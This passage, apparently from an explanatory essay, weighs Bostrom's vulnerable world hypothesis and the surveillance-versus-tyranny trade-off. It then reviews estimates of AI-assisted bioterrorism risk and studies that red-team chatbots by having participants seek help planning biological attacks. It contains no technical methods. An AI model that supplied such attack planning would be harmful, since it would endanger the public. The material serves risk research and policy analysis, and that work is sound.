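- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
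- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, or 9.1 on Myhrvold's scale. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. World output fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression.

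Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also covers dangers that don't come from small groups, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Watching individuals would do little to prevent such a strike, so he also discusses much stronger global governance.

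### How few people would be enough?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that people vary so much that almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, would be chosen by somebody among billions.

New technology could make these people a threat to civilisation if it made it very easy to cause moderate harm, which here means destroying a city. If each of the 8,000 tried to destroy a different city of a million people, and 15% succeeded, 1.2 billion people would die. The attackers would not need to cooperate.

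Extreme harm needs to be only moderately easy. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. Suppose the 8,000 form 1,600 such teams, and each team has a 0.1% chance of success. On average 1.6 teams succeed. If each success destroys a city of a million people, the expected toll is 1.6 million deaths, which is terrible but far below Bostrom's threshold. If a single success can kill billions, the chance of devastation is

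1 − 0.999^1,600 ≈ 80%.

### Why halving the number might help so little

A government could try to shrink the apocalyptic residual by changing what people want. Bostrom argues that even halving it would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a new technology would require for a disaster. He treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so the number is about as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000.

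Halving a number lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, a range of four powers of ten, halving the residual lowers the chance of disaster by 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 percentage points. If the range extends to a million, the chance falls by 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 points. A range of three powers would give 10 points, Bostrom's upper figure.

The same arithmetic applies to surveillance, because stopping half of the would-be attackers is equivalent to having half as many.

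| Share of attackers stopped | Powers of ten covered | Fall in risk, range of four powers | Fall in risk, range of six powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 1 | 25 points | 17 points |
| 99% | 2 | 50 points | 33 points |
| 99.9% | 3 | 75 points | 50 points |

This is why Bostrom wants prevention to be almost perfect. A police force that caught nine out of ten plotters would be very good by ordinary standards, but most of this danger would remain.

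For this figure, however, Bostrom assumes that such a technology already exists. If attacks are rare and unlikely to succeed, halving the number of attempts roughly halves the risk, as in the ordinary formula for expected harm. For example, if each of the 1,600 teams had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.16%, or 0.08% with half as many teams. Measures that stop half of all plots would then be much more valuable than one would conclude from Bostrom's 5% to 10%.

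### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom finds the other general responses inadequate. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when other people can repeat a discovery, and controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. The remaining option is to intercept attackers while they prepare.

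To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers how a government could misuse the system.

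Bostrom calculates that at a hypothetical cost of about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year, about fifteen times the increase in American counterterrorism spending that Mueller and Stewart criticised. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of ordinary crime.

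Even without those savings, the price isn't the main problem. At $7 million per life, 1.2 billion deaths would cost $8,400 trillion. A system that removed the whole risk would be worth at least $1.1 trillion a year if the yearly chance of devastation were at least about one in 7,500. But this calculation leaves out what people would lose by living under constant surveillance.

It also leaves out false suspects. Bostrom expects that once attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that number, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. At the 1% error rate from the earlier example of American mass screening, it would flag 80 million innocent people.

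Bostrom also worries that a threat could emerge faster than a government could build the Panopticon. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. The government would then have days or hours to respond, but building the system would take years. It could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of it. He adds that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a more dangerous project begun in a panic.

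### What does Bostrom recommend?

Bostrom argues in the paper that if a technology lets a few people devastate civilisation, and no narrower measure can stop them, then states need the ability to intercept almost every attempt. He considers this a reason to support surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he doesn't give that probability. He also writes that the paper says "almost nothing about the potential downsides", which he considers well known, and that he has not reached an overall verdict. Futurism's *Big Brother*, a report on a talk he gave at a TED conference, put his position more strongly, saying he argues that mass government surveillance "will be necessary".

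Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending total surveillance. In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that he only analyses it. The essay's writer pointed to the policy summary at the top of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general ability to handle such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Anyone who already expects a black ball would read the summary as a recommendation.

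The conditional claim is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. If a cheap vaccine would protect everyone from a new weapon, the weapon doesn't make devastation likely and so isn't a black ball. The claim therefore doesn't settle whether a government should build the Panopticon, which depends on how likely such a weapon is, whether people could develop a defence in time, and what harm the surveillance would do.

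### Is destruction getting easier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He says he has never seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, planes, hacking or anything else. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and who saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

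These observations count against Myhrvold's claim that the cost of killing has already collapsed. They matter less for Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one exceptional invention. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives up to 1944. Even Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, was sure the bomb would never go off, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

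Nielsen describes a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and global governance remain as weak as they are now. He thinks many technology enthusiasts take this for granted. To show how they might be wrong, he imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary fires but the sand would burn across the whole surface if somebody learned how to light it. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be easy.

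The example shows that long experience of safety can mislead, but not how likely it is to mislead us. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way. He also argues that whether a simple "recipe for ruin" exists depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. A disease that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one. People can therefore make their world less vulnerable by preparing for dangers.

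Hanson also objects that "bad cases make bad law", a legal saying that warns against designing general rules around extreme situations. Some unlikely disasters may be reasons for stronger government and others for weaker government, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He wants people to look for new dangers from strong governance as energetically as Bostrom looks for new benefits. His argument resembles the "many muggers" reply to Pascal's mugging, which says that giving in to the mugger might cause a disaster as bad as refusing might.

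### How many people want mass death?

The estimate of one person in a million is a guess. The true number may be much lower if, as Pinker argued, few people want senseless destruction.

If the residual were 80 people instead of 8,000, the risk in Bostrom's model would fall by 33 to 50 percentage points. This is a strong objection to the scenario in which hundreds of attackers each destroy a city, but a much weaker objection to one in which a single successful attacker is enough.

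The number of people who would want to destroy the world may also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that cruel governments create some of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to tyranny, and tyranny produces more people like her.

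The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how large the effect would be. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the residual would raise the risk by only 5 to 7.5 percentage points. If surveillance stopped 99% of attackers, tyranny would have to multiply their number by a hundred to cancel the benefit. The effect matters more if attacks are rare, because doubling the number of attackers would then about double the risk.

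Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world. Before anyone resorts to that, he wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so they can identify the dangerous ones in advance. He also wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and help people leave them.

### Slowing dangers and speeding up defences

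Bostrom also proposes a partial alternative to surveillance, which he calls differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order matters because a defence that arrives before the danger may prevent any harm. Even a month's delay can help when there is some chance of an attack each month.

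*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues for faster progress in general, assuming that every dangerous technology has an antidote. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one danger and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the danger half the time. If they draw ten at a time, both come out together 9% of the time, which raises the chance of never facing the danger without its antidote from 50% to about 55%.

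Faster progress would also shorten such a period. Suppose the antidote comes ten years after the danger, and the chance of a disastrous attack in the meantime is 2% a year. The total chance is then 18%. If progress were twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the chance would be 10%.

But a defence must also be put in place after it is discovered. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. If distributing the antidote takes another five years however fast scientists work, the chance of disaster is 26% at the normal speed of research and 18% at double speed. Faster progress still helps in this example, but less than it first seemed to, and it also brings the danger closer. The essay's writer replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is powerful and cheap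 enough to counter the danger when both appear together. That answers the objection, but makes it less likely that every danger has an antidote.

The essay also questions whether governments can choose the right technologies to slow down. Broad restrictions can delay defences as well as weapons, and peaceful companies are more likely to obey them than hostile states are. It therefore argues for funding beneficial research over banning dangerous research. Nielsen agrees that defences need support, because they benefit everyone and private companies therefore produce too few of them. He suggests taxing technologies that harm people who neither make nor use them.

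Bostrom's main reservation is that some dangers may have no adequate defence, or none for a very long time. In those cases, slowing a technology down only delays the danger.

### Tyranny as a competing catastrophe

Bostrom accepts that the Panopticon could protect a dictator from rebellion, or help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a fanatical group captured it, no free country would remain to show a better way to live.

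*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would be a catastrophic risk. States have come much closer to the 15% threshold than terrorists have. According to the essay, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodians, and communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed upwards of 100 million people. Estimates of the last figure vary widely, but 100 million deaths over a century would average a million a year, more than a hundred times the recent annual toll from terrorism.

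Even rulers who sincerely wanted to protect humanity would first have to stay in power, which would give them a reason to crush opponents and to block inventions that might strengthen rivals. They would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for themselves. The essay concludes that such a state would probably increase the total risk.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a related worry that a "global security elite" would decide what humanity's safety requires and pursue the interests of powerful countries in everyone's name. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government can end emergency measures when a threat has passed, but the risk that somebody will invent a terrible weapon never passes, so measures against it could become permanent.

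So far, totalitarian governments have been short-lived by historical standards. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), notes that Hitler's regime fell in under thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or an accident. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarizes his answer: the regimes ended because they were defeated in war, or because new leaders relaxed control partly because freer countries were doing better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries for comparison, and surveillance would help it find opponents.

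Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating one. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is "much lower", but it is discussing a tyranny that never ends, which is less likely than one that lasts a thousand years. In a newer version of its page, also called *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the charity says that no totalitarian state has "even come close" to the dominance it would need.

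### Comparing the two catastrophes

In terms of expected harm, the Panopticon is worthwhile only if

fall in chance of devastation × harm of devastation > rise in chance of tyranny × harm of tyranny.

Caplan's 5% chance over a thousand years is about one in 20,000 per year. Suppose the tyranny lasts a thousand years and kills a million people a year, or a billion in total. If each victim loses 40 years of life, the total loss is 40 billion years. Devastation that kills 1.2 billion people would take 48 billion years of life, so the two are about equally bad by this measure.

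But billions of others would also live under the tyranny. If it makes each year of life 10% less valuable for eight billion people, a thousand years of it is as bad as losing another 800 billion years of life. The tyranny is then more than seventeen times as bad as the devastation.

The next table shows the yearly chance of devastation without the Panopticon at which the system's benefits would equal its harm, assuming it would remove 90% of the risk.

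| Rise in yearly chance of tyranny | Break-even chance, counting deaths only | Break-even chance, counting lost freedom too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 10 |

In the first row, the Panopticon would double Caplan's estimate. Someone who puts the yearly chance of devastation at 1% should accept it in that row, however much they value freedom. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should accept it only in that row, and only if they ignore the loss of freedom.

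We can't tell from past attacks which of these people is closer to the truth. With an exponent of 2.4, the historical power law predicts an attack that kills 1.2 billion people about once in a billion years. Almost the entire case for the Panopticon therefore depends on the chance that a new technology will break the historical pattern, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Nobody knows how many people belong to the apocalyptic residual either, or what share of them the system would stop. Caplan admits that his figure involves guesswork, and it covers every route to a totalitarian world government, so it doesn't show how much the Panopticon would add to the risk.

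The table does show how much the design of the system matters. If safeguards reduced the added risk of tyranny from one in 2,000 to one in 20,000, the chance of devastation needed to justify surveillance would also fall to a tenth. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the safety gained from surveillance is worth the risk to political freedom, and suggests looking for ways to make surveillance more compatible with privacy and public oversight.

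Nielsen similarly asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He hasn't yet produced a design, but he is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised that the NSA and the technology companies have done so little harm to individuals, given how much they know, though he doesn't consider them a model. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen.

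## An estimate of deaths from lone attackers helped by AI

Bostrom gives no figure for the chance that a new technology will let a few people kill millions. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit AI policy institute GovAI, has estimated this chance for AI and deliberately started epidemics. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he estimates how many people lone attackers might kill each year with such epidemics, and how far AI could raise that number. His "lone" attackers include very small groups, but not states or large organisations.

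AI companies already test whether their models could help someone with dangerous biological work. A test might show that a model lets one more graduate in ten complete a difficult laboratory task, but not how many more people would die, because that also depends on how many graduates want to do harm, whether anyone stops them, and what happens if they succeed. Righetti built a simple risk model to account for these factors.

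### From skilled people to deaths

Righetti sorts potential attackers into three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates, and other people with enough money to try. He then estimates six inputs. These are his figures for a world without the AI he is worried about.

| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
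| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's survey describes the third row as a success rate, but his tables label it as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. Treating it as a success rate gives figures much closer to his results.

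Multiplying the first four numbers in each column and adding the three results gives about 0.008 attempts a year by people capable of succeeding, or one every 120 years. A fifth of those attempts would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of one is about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti reports. People with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of this risk, though they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model.

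Righetti then supposes that AI passes two thresholds. In a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who complete a demanding laboratory task within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI than without it. AI also helps graduates write attack plans that judges appointed by the American national security community rate as satisfactory. He calls this combination an "AI Lab & Ops Coach".

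In the model, the graduates' laboratory success rate rises from 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubles the rate for people with doctorates, multiplies it by ten for everyone else, and assumes that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI had improved their chances. He leaves the third row unchanged. AI would help people with planning, but those who reached that stage only because of AI would probably be less able than those who can reach it now.

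With these changes, a capable attacker would try about once every 18 years, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 1.1%, compared with Righetti's own figure of 1.05%. Science graduates would account for 60% of the danger. A trial of graduates would measure only one of the changes, the rise in their laboratory success rate. If that rate rose to 11% and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.5%, a threefold rise, compared with a sevenfold rise from all the changes together. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgement about the other groups and about people's motives.

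### Which inputs are measured?

Righetti considers the first and last inputs the best supported. The first is based on American statistics on how many people earn the relevant degrees, although he had to judge how many of them have enough money and how to extend the figures to the rest of the world. The last is based on historians' records of deaths in past epidemics, and on the judgement that a deliberate epidemic would have a similar toll.

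The four inputs in between are mostly judgement. Righetti had earlier studies and forecasts to draw on for laboratory success, but he cites no data for the chance of carrying out the rest of the plan. He says the evidence is weakest for people's willingness to attack and for the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic.

Willingness is also the input that most needs checking. Righetti's rates are lower than Bostrom's guess that one person in a million would destroy civilisation, but they apply to a single year and a single method. At these rates, two or three people worldwide would try each year if those without the skill were as likely to try as those with it. Very few such attempts are on record. Most failures may go unnoticed, or people without the skill may rarely try, but the rates may also be too high.

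In the model, the effect of changing one input also depends on the others. If a tenth of science graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed, the expected toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If instead one graduate in a million were willing to attempt an attack each year, it would stay below 33,000. If both happened, it would exceed 100,000. A tool that makes attacks easier could also make them more attractive, and laboratory trials would not detect that second effect.

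### Why the range matters as much as the middle

The next table gives the results from Righetti and his model's reviewers. "With AI" means that AI has passed both thresholds and nobody has added safeguards. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | Yearly chance now | Yearly chance with AI | Deaths per year now | Deaths per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
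| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts among them | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Multiplying Righetti's 1.05% chance by his 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but his headline total is 14,000. The two differ because the 2.5 million is a mean, while his total is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, the value that half of the runs exceed. Each of the 100,000 runs picks a random value for every input from its plausible range and multiplies them. He thinks an epidemic could kill anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million people, and the largest tolls pull the mean up. If the tolls follow a log-normal curve with that range, the median is only 1 million. Dividing 14,000 by 1.05% gives 1.3 million, so the typical run used a toll much closer to the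 median than to the mean.

Righetti gives the median of his runs, but expected harm is an average, which can be far higher. If three equally likely runs gave 1,000, 14,000 and 300,000 deaths, the median would be 14,000 but the average would be 105,000. Righetti doesn't give the average of his runs, but if they follow a log-normal curve with his median and the width of his range, it is about 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 12,000 using medians. About half of the 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of runs.

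Righetti's range for the deaths that AI would add includes both 1,000 and 12,000 a year, and the difference can also change what a government should do. If AI would add 12,000, a safeguard that costs $10 billion a year and prevents half of those deaths would cost $1.7 million per life saved, which American regulators would normally accept. If AI would add only 1,000, the same safeguard would cost $20 million per life saved, and they would normally refuse.

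Even Righetti's figure for the present is far above the historical pattern. If about half of the epidemics in his model would kill at least a million people, lone attackers would cause one that large about once every 1,300 years. The power law fitted to past attacks gives one attack of that size every 60,000 years, counting all attackers and all methods. His estimate therefore rests mostly on his reasons for expecting biological attacks to depart from the pattern, and very little on past terrorism.

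### Asking experts and forecasters

Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts who had disagreed in print, and asked everyone to spend about five hours on the review. Reviewers could change any input, then give a different estimate if they found the model's answer implausible.

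The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's or somewhat lower. The largest difference was in how many people AI would make capable of an attack, which Righetti put at 981,000 and the median expert at 350,000. The reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning, which probably influenced them, so their agreement supports his estimates less than independent answers would. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input didn't overlap. Among the experts, the median chance of an epidemic tripled with AID while the median death toll rose by less than half, which is possible because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person.

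A larger survey avoided the first problem because its participants never saw Righetti's estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Righetti worked on both and used the survey's answers in his model. The survey also counted accidents and attacks by larger groups, so its figures should be higher than his.

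The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also asked about safeguards. If AI let half of all non-experts do the laboratory work, the median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 1.25%. If AI companies also protected their models against misuse, and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. Since each epidemic in the survey kills at least 100,000 people, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so the safeguards would be worth at least $7.4 billion a year.

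Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most people in the survey thought AI would not match the top virologists on the written test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 77 forecasters to predict how much AI would help novices during a trial in a real laboratory (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate, but AI made no significant difference. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions, and virologists made the least accurate.

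The trial's result only slightly changed the forecasters' estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the case where a future trial finds that AI raises novices' success from 5% to 25%. So they think a fivefold rise in novices' success would roughly double the danger, a weaker link than in Righetti's model. That makes sense if they expect much of the danger to come from accidents and from people who are already experts.

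Their median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before the trial's result came out, a quarter of them put the yearly chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Inventing scenarios, or doing without numbers

Righetti and the forecasters estimated a danger that somebody had already described. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more worried about dangers that nobody has thought of, because analysts leave them out of their estimates. Suppose ten kinds of disaster each add 100 expected deaths a year. An analyst who thinks of only six will report 600 expected deaths a year instead of 1,000, even if she estimates each of those six correctly.

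They propose a method for finding the missing disasters. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing rare losses, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their answers with its earlier estimates, publishes the result and writes another story. The writers don't make the estimates themselves because a vivid story can frighten its own writer. Sceptical underwriters can decide that the chance is close to zero, so the method could calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

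The proposal is modelled on a real exercise in which the American government asks insurers how much they would lose in a detailed, hypothetical terrorist attack. The questions are mainly about the size of the loss, which insurers can estimate fairly well because they know what buildings and medical care cost. They have no comparable knowledge of how likely an unprecedented attack is, which is harder to estimate.

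Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for an imagined disaster can't be checked against reality. They model errors as making the loss estimates less precise but cancelling out on average. But if underwriters share a bias, as the virologists may have done about AI, asking them about more stories won't remove it. Any one precise story also has a tiny probability, so the agency would have to combine similar stories without counting the same danger twice.

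Kempkey and colleagues use the usual formula for expected harm, based on the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity, but they don't put a number on any of the three. They ask whether small wars make catastrophic terrorism more harmful as AI improves, and answer in the likelihood terms that British intelligence analysts use. For example, they think it "highly likely" that skills learned in war zones will raise the success rate, and a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will raise the number of deaths. Overall, they think it "likely or probable" that small wars increase the expected harm.

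They warn that these phrases describe how confident they are that something will increase, not by how much. This caution is appropriate given their evidence. The rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, shows how quickly an armed group can adopt a new method, but it hardly helps to estimate the chance of an attack that kills a million people.

Ratings this cautious can't guide spending. A "highly likely" increase could be 1% or tenfold, and an official deciding whether to spend $10 billion needs to know which. She will have to assume a number anyway, and nobody can check it unless she writes it down. Righetti's model is more useful for this purpose, even if its answer is wrong, because a reader who doubts one input can change it and see how the estimate changes.

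### Attackers who respond

Some critics think this kind of calculation is wrong for terrorism even when the numbers are good. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) examined a far more elaborate model that the American government had built two years earlier. It found mathematical mistakes, and much more detail than the data could support. It also questioned the model's use of event trees to represent terrorists' behaviour. Event trees split an attack into a chain of steps and give each step a probability. Engineers use them to study how a power station might fail, but terrorists choose how to carry out an attack.

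Brown and Cox (2011) develop this objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, a reply to analysts who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the chance of an attack and the chance of a natural disaster. If experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, a terrorist who learns of the ranking might avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem too hard, and choose the third. The ranking would then be wrong because he had learned of it. Another terrorist, unsure what would work, might choose the attack that the experts think most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking could turn out to be right.

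Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because terrorists may also know things that the government doesn't. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The government can either cut the death toll of one attack to 100,000 or cut the tolls of both to 200,000 each. It would naturally expect the terrorist to choose B, in which case protecting only against B would save the most lives.

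| Defence | Lives saved if the terrorist simply picks B | Lives saved if he first finds out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against B only | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Protect partly against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, he has a 40% chance of learning that it won't and switching to A. Partial protection against both is then better. The government's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but it made the wrong choice because it ignored what the terrorist might learn. In a reply to their critics, Brown and Cox add that asking intelligence analysts to guess what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know more.

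Brown and Cox object to treating an attacker's choice as a fixed probability, but not to quantifying terrorism. They recommend considering every plausible set of probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad, which resembles the approach that Willis and colleagues prefer.

Their examples concern one terrorist choosing between targets or methods. Righetti adds up the behaviour of millions of people, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone, so the objection applies less to his estimate for the present. He also accounts for one kind of response by assuming that AI would make more people willing to attempt an attack.

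The forecasts about safeguards are more vulnerable. The predicted fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on how attackers would respond to the safeguards, and some would look for another method. If a third of the prevented attempts went ahead in another, equally dangerous form, the yearly chance would be about 0.7% rather than 0.4%. The safeguards would still remove more than half of the increase. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal has a different weakness, which is that terrorists could read the stories and estimates the agency would publish.

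## Tests of whether AI gives novices dangerous skills

Righetti's model assumes that AI would let many more people do difficult laboratory work, and researchers can test this assumption. They call this kind of effect uplift, meaning how much more successful a person is at a task with a tool than without it. The same person can't learn a skill for the first time both with and without AI, so the better studies randomly assign people to two groups, give only one group AI, and compare the results.

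### Early tests of written plans

In a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training asked chatbots to help them plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that AI would soon put the means to start a pandemic within reach of people with little training. But the exercise had no comparison group, so the students might have learned as much from a search engine.

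Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, set this exercise beside three later studies.

| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT exercise, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Possible uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant uplift |
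| Anthropic, 2024 | Not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

In the RAND study, participants worked in teams with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and researchers scored their plans. Grouping participants into teams left fewer than 45 plans to compare, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Anthropic reported its result in the document it published with its Claude 3 model. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in all three 2024 studies, so they are less independent than they appear.

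Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological attacks. They argued that chatbots added little to what people could find online, and that finding information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people have. They did not rule out that later models could be more dangerous.

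Peppin and colleagues' argument about stages is weaker than it seems. Suppose 20% of would-be attackers could make a workable plan, 5% could do the laboratory work, and the two abilities are unrelated. Then 1% could do both. If AI enabled 80% to make a plan, 4% could do both, so the number of capable attackers would quadruple even though the laboratory work is as hard as before. The argument is stronger if the same people tend to have both abilities. If everyone who can do the laboratory work can already make a plan, 5% could do both with or without AI.

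Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued the opposite in 2025, that the AI models of the time already raised the risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), outlines the case for this view, which is that safety tests exaggerate how much a person has to learn by hand and that current models can accurately guide someone through difficult laboratory work. None of the studies in the table tried to determine whether a novice could follow such guidance.

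### A trial in a real laboratory

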